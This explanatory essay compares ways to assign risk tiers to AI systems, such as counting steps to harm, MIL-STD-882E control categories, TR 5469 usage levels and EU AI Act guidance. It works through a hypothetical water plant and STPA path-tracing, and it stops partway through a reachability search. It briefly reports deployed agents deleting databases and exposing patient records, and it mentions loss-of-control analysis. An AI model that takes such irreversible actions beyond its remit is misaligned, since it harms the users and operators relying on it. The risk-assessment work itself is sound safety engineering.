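# Classifying AI Risk by Whether Outputs Can Reach Harmful Actuators

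## Background: outputs, actuators and the paths between them

Companies and regulators often sort AI systems into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny each system gets before and during use. One way to choose a tier is to trace the system's outputs and check whether they can cause something dangerous to act, such as a pump, a weapon, a payment system or a person with authority.

*Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical future in which 7,801 wastewater plants in 47 countries rely on a large language model (LLM). In the lowest-use scenario, each plant calls the model 80 times a day. Four of those calls check compliance and draft reports, and six recommend chemical doses and ways to manage the sludge. Suppose a plant went further than this scenario and let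 the recommended dose set the dosing pump. Many people would put reporting and dosing in different risk tiers even though the same model does both, because someone reading a report may catch an error, while the pump would put a wrong dose into the water.

Utilities already use AI for both kinds of work. *An AI series* (2026), an article from the American Water Works Association, describes staff at DC Water who give repetitive office work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through software tools. The agents track which people need contacting and follow up with them. Xylem, a company that sells water technology, reports that Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 treatment plants, has piloted generative AI to optimise chemical dosing.

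### The claim

Intuitively, a system whose outputs cannot reach a harmful actuator needs less scrutiny than one whose outputs can.

Practitioners in finance already reason this way. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) rate an agent that works entirely alone but can only read data as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The assistant is rated as riskier despite the human supervision because its output can move money as soon as the person approves it. This ranking covers only the risk from the systems' actions, and they add that access to sensitive data can raise the risk of a read-only system considerably. They also rate each deployment rather than the product in general, because an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent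 with credentials for live systems.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes an agent's tendency to misbehave, which depends on the underlying model, from its ability to cause harm by misbehaving, which depends on its tools. An agent that can only analyse may deceive its user, but it cannot act. Agents in live use have deleted databases and exposed patient records, and Stein attributes those incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, likewise says that once a model can make payments, erase data or start equipment, its failures "are no longer merely informational".

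AI agents are increasingly given tools that act on the outside world. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that such tools, as opposed to those for reading or analysing, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which show what people fetched for their agents but not what the agents did with the tools.

### Outputs, actuators, paths and gates

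An output is anything an AI system emits that something else can read, such as text, a score, code, a command or a database record. It counts as an output even if no one regards it as an instruction.

Engineers use "actuator" for a device that does physical work, such as a valve or a motor. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, uses the word in that sense. It places actuators at level 0 of the Purdue Model, a common map of industrial networks that runs from field devices up to the business systems at levels 4 and 5. Setting risk tiers requires a broader definition, in which an actuator is anything that changes the world when told to, whether a machine, a software service that releases payments, or a shift supervisor with authority to change a dose.

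A case from drug discovery shows why people belong on the list of actuators. Researchers took an algorithm built to find medicines and had it look for toxic compounds instead, and in six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. No machine was attached to it, so if only machines counted as actuators, it would have been placed in the lowest tier. Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining "Killer AI"*, observe that an algorithm cannot perform a physical act, so some other mechanism has to do the harm. They count the separate decisions that must follow the output before anyone gets hurt. Here there are two, making the weapon and using it. The worse the possible harm, the more such decisions they require before they clear the system of direct responsibility. They are concerned with liability rather than tiers, and they admit that the thresholds need case-by-case judgement.

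A path is a chain of steps by which an output could affect what an actuator does. The report-drafting job at the plant has a path to the coagulant pump, even though the model has no direct connection to it. If the model writes that phosphorus removal was poor last week, a supervisor could read the draft and raise the coagulant dose, which would speed up the pump.

A gate is a point on a path where a person, program or rule is supposed to stop or check an output. It counts as a gate even if it fails, so whether it works has to be tested separately. In one scenario that Xu and colleagues describe, the plant's own controllers are a gate because they make the final decision on equipment settings, with fixed limits on how fast a setting may change and how long it must hold. An instruction to the model is not a gate, because it can influence an output but cannot stop one that ignores it. In *Neuro-Agentic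 Control* (2026), for example, an LLM proposes how much to drain from a water tank and for how long, and its prompt lists the actuators it may use and the actions it may not take. That list is only an instruction, but the system also evaluates each proposed strategy before acting, and this evaluation could serve as a gate.

### Connection, influence and likely harm

A network diagram is a poor guide to a system's tier because it shows connections rather than influence. An output can be connected to an actuator without influencing it, or influence it through a path the diagram doesn't show.

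An AI system can be connected to a plant without being able to influence it through that connection. CISA encourages plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. A model receiving data over such a link can see the plant's readings but cannot send anything back over it. A system can also influence a plant without being connected to it, as the draft report does. In the same guidance, CISA warns that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe operating conditions, and that operators who rely on an AI may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. In the second case, the influence comes from what the model left out. Segmenting the network does not block influence that passes through an operator's judgment.

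Influence, in turn, is not the same as likely harm. Stein notes that a wide range of possible actions is not itself a harm, only room for one. A rough calculation separates the two. For one actuator over one year, the expected number of harmful events is

N × p × g

where N is the number of outputs, p is the share that would do harm if carried out, and g is the share of those harmful outputs that get past every gate and move the actuator. In the busiest scenario from Xu and colleagues, the plant consults the model about dosing and sludge once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. Suppose, with invented rates, that one recommendation in a hundred would be harmful and that the controllers let through one in a hundred of those. The result is 0.876, a little under one harmful event a year. Two reassuring percentages have produced a yearly accident.

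The formula also shows why the claim is attractive. If g is exactly zero, the model's mistakes cannot reach the actuator, so for this actuator an assessor does not need to know how good the model is or estimate p, which is hard to measure. If g is merely small, mistakes seldom reach the actuator, but the assessor still has to estimate p. The value of g can also change, since a controller that stops 99% of ordinary errors may stop a much smaller share of outputs that someone has designed to get past it.

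### Tiers by field of use and tiers by capability

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that determine in advance which precautions apply. The definition does not require tiers to be based on whether a system's outputs can reach harmful actuators. Most existing schemes are based mainly on other factors, although some recent ones score an agent's authority to act.

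The European Union's AI Act sorts many systems by what people use them for. An annex to the Act lists eight categories of high-risk use, and systems in them carry duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has moved the deadline for those duties back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties. The reasoning behind tiers by field is sound but limited. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the same ability has graver worst-case consequences in biological design or infrastructure control than elsewhere. A field is also easy to recognise. In a survey experiment by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications of AI systems. They judged a system's impact and setting more reliably than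 its autonomy or its technical traits. This is a problem for tiering by reach, which depends on the kind of technical detail that respondents found hard. But tiers based on field alone are coarse. They would put the drafting job and the dosing job together, since both serve a wastewater plant.

Capability tiers classify a model by what it can do. The AI Act also has a tier of this kind, which treats general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones as a possible source of systemic risk (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In mid-2025 Caputo and colleagues found that most risk management for advanced AI relied on capability tests, such as measuring how much more a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen than an ordinary internet search does. These tests are fairly simple to run and don't require the tester to estimate how likely a disaster is. Their known faults are that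 a model may be weak in general but strong in one dangerous area, and that a test result gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A capability test also can't distinguish between the plant's two jobs, because the same model does both. Capability still matters to an assessor who prefers to classify by reach, because a capable enough system may find a path that nobody mapped. Caputo and colleagues want tiers to be based on causal pathways from a model's traits to actual harm, which is close to classifying by reach.

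### What security research contributes

Computer-security researchers have spent some fifty years on the problem of establishing that one part of a system cannot affect another. In the 1970s, large shared computers held secrets alongside programs that untrusted people had written, and the machines' designers had to establish whether a secret could affect anything an outsider could observe. Integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted to steer an action, raises the reverse question of whether data from a doubtful source can affect something that matters. Assigning a risk tier by reach requires answering that same question, with an AI output as the doubtful data and an actuator as the thing that matters.

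That research produced a strict definition of having no effect, called noninterference, and methods for labelling data and following the label through a program, known as taint tracking. It also showed that a value can influence a program's result without being copied into it, as when the program uses the value to choose between two branches. Much the same happens when the supervisor reads the draft report and raises the dose.

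Most of these tools suit programs whose code someone can inspect, but AI outputs soon travel beyond such programs, most often into human decisions. Many LLM tools in process control only advise an operator. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) is unusual in giving a model authority over an entire running chemical process. Whether an advisory tool's output reaches an actuator depends on what the operator does with the advice. If operators nearly always accept it, requiring their approval blocks very little.

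A path can also run through a shared data store, in a file that nobody thinks of as a command. Plants keep a database of past readings, called a historian, and CISA describes predictive models that use it to work out when equipment needs maintenance. If the report-drafting LLM is also allowed to write its summaries of plant conditions to that database, those summaries could affect the maintenance schedule, possibly months later, without anyone having decided to connect the systems.

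A path from a model's output to an actuator can also run through other models. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, a second that uses it to build a transaction and a third that submits the transaction. No single agent can do all three steps, so an assessor who rated each one separately could give the first a low tier even though the group moves money. The influence of one model on another is even harder to trace when the second learns from the first's outputs, because that influence is spread through the second model's parameters.

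An assessor who tiers by reach therefore has to work in a certain order. The assessor first settles what the tier measures, then lists the harmful actuators, maps every path to them, and defines "cannot affect" strictly enough to test. The next step is to trace outputs through ordinary software and decide which checks have the authority to release an output. People, shared stores and other models each need their own tests. All of this has to come before the assessor can measure the influence that remains after every gate and assign a tier. The assessor then has to review the tier whenever the model becomes more capable or someone adds a connection.

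## Choosing what the tiers measure

Anyone who sets up tiers has to decide which property determines a system's tier. Published schemes have used the number of steps between an output and the harm, the software's authority over equipment, the possibility that an output influences a safety mechanism, and the strength of its influence on a decision. The same system can fall into different tiers under different schemes, mostly because the schemes differ in how much protection they assume a person between the output and the harm provides.

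### The number of steps to harm

Summers and Coronado, who count the decisions between an output and an injury, call each of those decisions a reaction. Under their rule, an AI system is directly responsible for a harm if

r < T(s)

where r is the number of reactions needed to bring the harm about, s is its severity, and T is a threshold that rises with severity. They sort severity into four levels: harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. They give no values for T. A system whose output needs only one reaction is always directly responsible, so T must be above 1 at every level. Beyond that, they leave the threshold to a panel of developers, academics and legislators.

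They define a reaction as "a sequentially dependent step that requires an external decision-making agency" between the output and the harm. Each reaction must depend on the step before it, and the next step must depend on the reaction. They apply this definition to Molly Russell, a girl who took her own life in 2017 after Instagram's and Pinterest's algorithms filled her feeds with material romanticising self-harm. They count one reaction, her suicide, and exclude her distress because she did not choose it.

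The definition works less well for their other example, the algorithm that listed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. They count two reactions, making the weapon and using it, but they admit that each step "can be broken down infinitely". Making the weapon involves buying chemicals, finding a laboratory and hiring chemists, and each of those has parts of its own. They therefore merge any sub-steps that can happen in any order. The chemicals can arrive before or after the laboratory is ready, so getting the chemicals and preparing the laboratory count as one reaction. But nobody can mix chemicals before acquiring them, so by the same rule acquiring and mixing are separate reactions, which brings the total to three. An assessor who wanted a lower tier could keep splitting steps until r reached the threshold.

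Summers and Coronado are also unclear about who can react. They first describe a reaction as a human action, then allow a robot or another AI system to make the decision, adding that for the systems they were studying in 2023, a human had to make it. If AI agents' decisions count as reactions, the data-retrieving agent in Hsu and colleagues' group of three is two reactions away from the payment, and a company could lower its tier by dividing the work among more agents without making the payment any safer. An assessor who counts steps should therefore count only human decisions.

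Even a correct count is a poor guide to likelihood. Suppose three managers review each harmful recommendation in turn, and each independently approves 95% of those they see. About 86% get through all three. A single careful manager who approves 10% stops far more, yet the path with three managers looks safer by the count.

Still, the measure has advantages. An outsider can apply it without seeing the model or its code. It treats people as part of the path, which many engineering schemes do only partly. It comes from proximate cause, the legal test of whether an act contributed enough to an injury to create liability, so courts would find it familiar. Raising the threshold with severity keeps a weapon-designing algorithm under scrutiny even though people must make and use the weapon before anyone dies.

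### Authority over equipment

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) ranks the risk of most hazards by severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control over hardware, because engineers can seldom determine how likely a single software function is to fail. Most software is specific to one application, so it has no useful failure history. This reason for using control instead of probability also applies to AI models.

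The standard has five control categories:

1. **Autonomous** software controls potentially safety-significant hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and safely intervene before an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous** software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also includes a display that requires an operator to take a set action immediately, if a fault or delay in the software would let the accident happen.
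3. **Redundant fault-tolerant** software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions also belongs here if the system has several such mechanisms.
4. **Influential** software gives operators safety-related information for their decisions, but they do not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
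5. Software with **no safety impact** has no authority over safety-significant hardware, supplies no safety-significant information and does not carry such information between other systems.

These definitions cover more than direct control. A screen that sends no commands can be in category 2 if an operator depends on it for a warning. This covers one of CISA's concerns, that an operator will miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. Category 5 excludes even software that only passes on safety-significant data, so software doesn't qualify just because it isn't connected to a pump.

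The department then combines the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
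| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and test the software. At index 1 they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They may skip analysing the code at index 2, and both the design and the code at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no further work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

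This matrix sets the minimum work needed to find out how much the software adds to the risk. The department stresses that it is not an assessment of the risk itself. If a programme skips the work at index 1, its manager must record the software's contribution as a high risk, then either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk. Skipped work counts as a serious risk at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. This is a good rule to copy for AI tiers because it counts missing evidence against the system.

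Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the standard, explains that engineers start with an identified hazard and then ask how much control the software has over it. A program therefore gets a category for each hazard. For example, a model at a wastewater plant might be "influential" for phosphorus discharge and have "no safety impact" for a chlorine leak.

Read literally, the definitions that Smith reproduces conflict with the matrix. Influential software supplies safety-related information, and "safety-related" refers to accidents of marginal or negligible severity. The matrix nevertheless has entries for influential software where the accident would be critical or catastrophic, and under these definitions those entries could never apply. An assessor should settle this before using the scheme, because much advisory AI falls in that part of the matrix.

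Another difficulty with AI is that the control categories refer to hardware, so an agent that releases payments has no obvious place in them. The department lets programmes adapt the categories with approval, as the U.S. Air Force has done at one of its sites, and an assessor could write a version for payment services. The required analysis is a harder problem, because a neural network's behaviour comes from parameters it learned in training, while the code that runs it is fairly ordinary. Engineers could review every line of code at index 1 without examining what makes the model give a bad answer.

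This measure is useful because an assessor can apply it to a design before anyone has run the system, and without a failure rate. It also accounts for severity and leads directly to a list of work to do, which is the purpose of a tier.

### The possibility of influence

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, an international technical report on functional safety. This part of engineering deals with protective functions, such as a cut-off that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high. The report includes an example of a scheme that sorts AI by whether and how it could affect such a function.

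At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system. A1 applies if the AI can make that system's decisions automatically, and A2 applies if it cannot, for example when it only runs diagnostics. At level B, developers use the AI only while building the safety system. B1 applies if the function they develop with it can make automated decisions, and B2 applies if it cannot.

Level B covers a case that is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer has a model write the logic for a pump's cut-off and then closes the program. The cut-off still contains the model's output, even though the model is not connected to the plant when the pump runs and would not appear in a diagram of the working system.

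Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it is needed. Suppose a safety cut-off fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If a poor AI controller raises that need from once a year to fifty times a year, the expected number of failures rises from 0.001 to 0.05 a year, even though the cut-off itself hasn't changed. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

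The levels therefore measure how close a model is to the protection rather than to the equipment. A model that runs a pump all day could be at level C if a separate safety system guards the pump, while a model that only checks that safety system for faults is at A2. This makes sense to a safety engineer, who expects the protection to work whatever the controller does. For someone setting AI tiers, it means level C can contain both a model with full control of a plant and one that gives an occasional hint.

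A second scale in the report classifies the technology. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II can meet them only partly, but engineers know of further methods that can cover the rest. For class III, they know of no adequate methods. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III. Class III technology has no accepted route at any level from A1 to C, but at level D engineers can apply existing standards to technology of any class. Only level D allows a model to keep learning while in use.

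A class III model's claim to level D therefore depends on whether its segregation is "sufficient", a word the report does not define. It gives a sandbox and a hypervisor as examples, which keep programs apart on a computer. Neither prevents a supervisor from reading the model's output and switching off an alarm because of it. Since the report counts non-technical measures as part of functional safety and considers human factors, an assessor should include the model's influence through the supervisor, and the claim to level D would fail in this case.

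Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to TR 5469's picture of an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and a fairly ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. He contrasts this with adaptive flight control. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all use of its control surfaces, and its crew had to steer with the engines. NASA later built an MD-11 in which a neural network turned the pilots' usual inputs into changes in engine thrust. TR 5469's picture does not fit such a controller, because the AI is in the controller itself and its output is a command to actuators. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's advice does not apply to adaptive controllers, and that any added safety function must come between the controller and the actuators.

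His objection does not undermine the usage levels, since an assessor can place a controller at level C without knowing how it works internally. It does weaken the requirements attached to them. The report is meant to provide an appropriate set of requirements for class II technology at each level, but if Ladkin is right, engineers who build adaptive controllers will not find theirs in it. The report is also only guidance, although Ladkin notes that courts treat such documents as evidence of good practice. Anyone who relies on the levels should check whether the report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, has replaced them.

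Of these measures, the possibility of influence is the closest to the claim behind tiering by reach. Under it, a developer has to demonstrate that a system belongs in the lowest level, and the tools used to build a system are included. Its weakness is that level C, in the middle, does not distinguish a strong influence from a slight one.

### Strength of influence on a decision

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is part of a product, for example as its safety component, and the product already falls under EU safety law and needs a third-party assessment. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III. Under Article 6(3), the provider, usually the company that developed the system, may exempt an Annex III system that meets one of four conditions. These conditions are meant to identify systems that do not materially influence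 a decision, meaning that they affect neither its substance nor its outcome.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains the conditions with examples:

| What the provider intends the system to do | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Filing scanned visa documents in fixed folders | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
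| Improve the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Offering a substantially different plan |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Prepare for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that bear on a claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

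The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate someone's character, behaviour, performance or similar traits. For instance, a program that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions might meet the third condition, but it is still high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

This scheme uses the conditions as a proxy for influence, which nobody measures directly. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, without separately assessing whether the system poses a significant risk. The fourth condition depends on the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgment. General background information may count as preparation, but a specific recommendation counts as decisive, even if the officials who receive it usually ignore it. The EU's Court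 of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, although that ruling also considered how heavily lenders relied on the score.

According to the European Commission, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on its intended purpose, which a person in the loop does not change. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, or that it improves finished work, but a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring someone to approve its outputs. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can hardly also be a reason to take a system out of that class.

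The four schemes disagree most sharply about how much a human decision between the AI and the harm should count. For Summers and Coronado, every human decision on the path reduces the AI's responsibility. Under the Pentagon's standard, software can move from category 2 to category 3 if someone else has to complete its commands and redundant protections are in place. Under the Commission's draft, adding an approver does not change the classification. The draft is the better starting point for an assessor who does not yet know whether the approver ever rejects an output. However, if tests showed that the approver rejected most harmful outputs, the draft would give the provider no credit for it.

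The Commission also says that providers must treat several AI systems as one if they jointly produce outputs that materially influence an individual decision. Parts that would have been exempt on their own then lose the exemption. A procedural part can keep it only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure those outputs. The rule covers AI agents that work through linked actions. It would stop a company from evading the AI Act by dividing one risky system into several harmless-looking ones, a tactic that could also get around a count of steps.

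The draft is less clear about how far the rule goes for agents. In one paragraph, the Commission limits the rule to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. In another, it seems to deny the exemption to any part of an interconnected system of agents. A document-sorting agent in a larger group could therefore be exempt under one paragraph but not the other.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before putting the system on the market and register it in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies adjust the features that classification depends on to get a lower class. They point out that the duties increase with the class,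 so companies have a reason to try. The same danger arises in any scheme where the developer chooses the tier, including one based on reach.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final text by the end of the year. No final text seems to have appeared by early December. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, confirms the December 2027 date for the uses in Annex III and gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and only one had been published by October.

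Grading by influence on a decision has the advantage of covering harms that no machine physically carries out, such as the refusal of a visa or benefit. It also covers cases where a ranking or recommendation settles a matter before an official has looked at it. Its weakness is that "materially" has no numerical threshold, so readers have to rely mostly on the examples to judge what counts.

### One system under all four measures

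Suppose a wastewater plant uses an LLM to read sensor data and recommend a dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump and settle. An operator reads the recommendation and types a dose into the control system. Conventional controllers limit how fast the dose can change, which is enough to prevent an accident if the operator accepts a bad recommendation. The plant's engineers rate the worst dosing accident as critical.

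This case is serious when measured by the number of steps, because only one reaction, the operator's entry of the dose, separates the recommendation from the harm. Under this measure, one reaction makes the system directly responsible whatever the severity. The model's weekly report is rated the same way if a supervisor reads it and raises the dose, so the measure cannot distinguish an explicit recommendation from a remark in a report.

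If the tiers measure authority, the adviser is probably influential (category 4), because it informs the operator and nobody has to act on its output to avoid an accident. Category 4 with critical severity gives index 4, which requires only safety-specific testing. But if the screen has a button that the operator clicks to send the model's own dose to the pump, the model is arguably issuing a command for a person to complete, which is category 3. The index is then 3, and the engineers must also analyse the requirements and architecture. Hsu and colleagues' assistant, which drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, raises the same problem.

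Under TR 5469, the adviser is at level C if the controllers' limits are the plant's safety function, since bad advice would make the plant reach those limits more often. If engineers also place the LLM in class III, they have no accepted way to show that this use is safe. They would have to change the design until it qualified for level D, but it is hard to see how an adviser could qualify while anyone follows its advice.

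The AI Act treats the dosing adviser most leniently. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, which the European Commission takes to include wastewater treatment. But this applies only if the government has identified the plant's operator as a critical organisation and the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft excludes systems that only inform or optimise. The dosing adviser is therefore probably not high-risk and would not need the Article 6(3) exemption. If it did, it would fail the test for preparatory work because it makes a specific recommendation.

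That answer could change if the vendor sells the LLM as a general-purpose tool and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the European Commission would then treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The draft's examples also support different answers. The Commission counts some AI that detects worn parts in need of maintenance as a safety component, but it excludes a predictive-maintenance system for roads on the ground that the roads have other safeguards.

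The table compares the adviser with a version that sends its dose straight to the pump:

| Measure | Operator types in the dose | Model sets the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to harm | One reaction, directly responsible | No reactions, directly responsible |
| Authority over equipment | Category 4, index 4 | Category 2, index 2 |
| Possibility of influence | Level C | Level C |
| AI Act, draft guidelines | Probably not high-risk | Uncertain |

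Authority over equipment is the only measure that clearly separates the two designs. The AI Act might also separate them. In its draft, the Commission treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, and one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes as not high-risk. By analogy, a model that sets the pump is closer to the high-risk side. That would be slightly odd, since the Commission says human involvement doesn't affect the class, but the draft bases the distinction on whether the system protects safety directly.

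If tiers are based on reach, the lowest tier should include only systems whose outputs cannot influence a harmful actuator. Systems in that tier are excused from scrutiny, and a short list of duties or a long chain of approvals does not justify that if a system's outputs can still move the pump. Above the lowest tier, authority combined with severity is the most practical basis, because an assessor can judge both from the design. For this purpose, the categories should be changed to cover payment services and people with authority as well as hardware, and to give no credit for a human approver until someone has tested what the approver stops.

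Counting steps still helps assessors find the people on a path, but a high count should never lower a tier. Strength of influence would be a better basis for tiers than authority if assessors could measure it, and where they have measured it, the measurement should override the category. The department's matrix also requires a severity, which describes a particular accident with a particular piece of equipment. Assessors therefore need to list the actuators that could do harm before assigning any system a tier.

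## Listing the harmful actuators and drawing every path to them

It is safer for an assessor to start from the harm than from the AI system. The assessor names the unacceptable losses, lists the actuators that could cause them, and then looks for everything that can affect those actuators. An assessor who instead follows the system's outputs forward will mostly find the uses its owners already have in mind.

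Safety engineers have a procedure that runs in roughly this order, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is a way of finding hazards by examining control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and gets information back. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. Name the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command each part of the system and what information comes back.
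3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

### An invented water plant

A hypothetical plant disinfects drinking water with chlorine. An AI system, the adviser, recommends a chlorine dose to an operator, who enters a dose in the control system. The adviser also writes forecasts of water demand to a database, and a set-point program reads them and adjusts the dose between the operator's entries. The plant's engineers are using records of the adviser's recommendations to train a replacement controller that will set doses without an operator.

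Every dose request goes to a safety limiter, a program that adjusts the request, if needed, to fall between a minimum and a maximum before passing it to the dosing pump. The limiter reads both limits from the same database that holds the forecasts.

### From losses to actuators

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* uses a chemical reactor as its exercise. The reactor's losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, and its hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product.

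For the water plant, the losses could be illness among the people who drink the water and injury to staff. The hazards would be water with too much chlorine, water with too little to kill pathogens, and chlorine gas escaping into the building. "Pump failure" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one cause of a wrong dose, and an analyst who writes it down may stop looking for others.

For each hazard, the assessor then asks which actuators could put the plant in that state. The handbook leaves specific actuators until the last step, to keep the early diagrams simple, but an assessor who tiers by reach needs them at the start. Part of the inventory might look like this:

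| Actuator | Harm if it acts wrongly | Harm if it fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing pump | Adds too much chlorine | Leaves pathogens alive |
| Outlet valve to the town | Releases unsafe water | Cuts off homes and fire hydrants |
| Chemical-ordering service | Orders the wrong chemical | Lets the chlorine run out |
| Operator | Enters a wrong dose or silences an alarm | Misses a fault |
| Plant manager | Lifts a boil-water notice too early | Never issues one |

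The third step of STPA is the reason for the last column. A controller can cause a hazard by giving a command or by failing to give one. It can also cause one by giving a safe command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon.

Failures to act are easy to overlook when the AI's job is to watch for something. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag bomb threats. If the agent misses a threat, people may die because no officer responds. An inventory that lists only what the agent could set in motion would omit those officers.

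### What the arrows mean

An arrow in an STPA control structure means that one part of the system can send information to another, not that the other part will obey. Air traffic control has an arrow to the flight crew even though the radio may fail or the pilots may disregard an instruction. Leveson and Thomas also keep an unsafe command in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. If a plane's automatic brakes fail to engage on landing, the pilots can brake by hand, but the failure stays in the analysis because that safeguard may also fail.

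The assessor needs both rules to map the paths. They draw the arrow from the adviser to the operator before knowing how often the operator follows the advice, and they continue the path through the limiter before knowing what it stops.

STPA is narrower than tiering by reach in one respect. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for purposeful decisions, usually backed by authority. Under that definition, the adviser's recommendation is information rather than control, because the operator can ignore it. An assessor of reach should count commands, feedback and ordinary information, since any of them can change what the operator does.

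Several researchers have recently applied STPA to loss of control of AI, meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, allows LLM agents to be controllers, as well as people, teams and ordinary programs. Barrett and colleagues instead place the AI in the process that people are trying to control. They exclude AI that assists or replaces the human controller, and interactions between separate systems. Their list of causes would help the plant work out whether staff could shut the adviser down, but it was not designed to trace how the adviser affects the pump.

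*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company in which engineers control a coding agent and the agent changes the company's codebase. A model of the water plant also needs to show both directions of influence, because the adviser receives instructions from some people and influences others.

### Searching the graph

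Once the arrows are in place, a computer can find the paths. Each component, person or data store is a node, and each arrow is a directed edge. The plant has eight nodes and ten edges:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Operator | Recommended dose |
| Adviser | Database | Forecasts |
| Adviser | Training records | Past recommendations |
| Operator | Limiter | Dose request |
| Database | Set-point program | Forecasts |
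| Database | Limiter | Minimum and maximum dose |
| Set-point program | Limiter | Dose request |
| Training records | Replacement controller | Examples to learn from |
| Replacement controller | Limiter | Dose request, after installation |
| Limiter | Pump | Permitted dose |

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls one node an ancestor of another if the arrows form a path from the first to the second. The assessor wants to know whether the adviser is an ancestor of the pump.

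A reachability search finds every node with a path to the pump. It works backward from the pump, first collecting every node with an edge into it, which here is only the limiter. The next round adds the four nodes with edges into the limiter: the operator, the set-point program, the replacement controller and the database. The third round adds the adviser and the training records. The fourth adds nothing, so the search stops. It examines each edge only once, so it stays fast on a graph with thousands of nodes.

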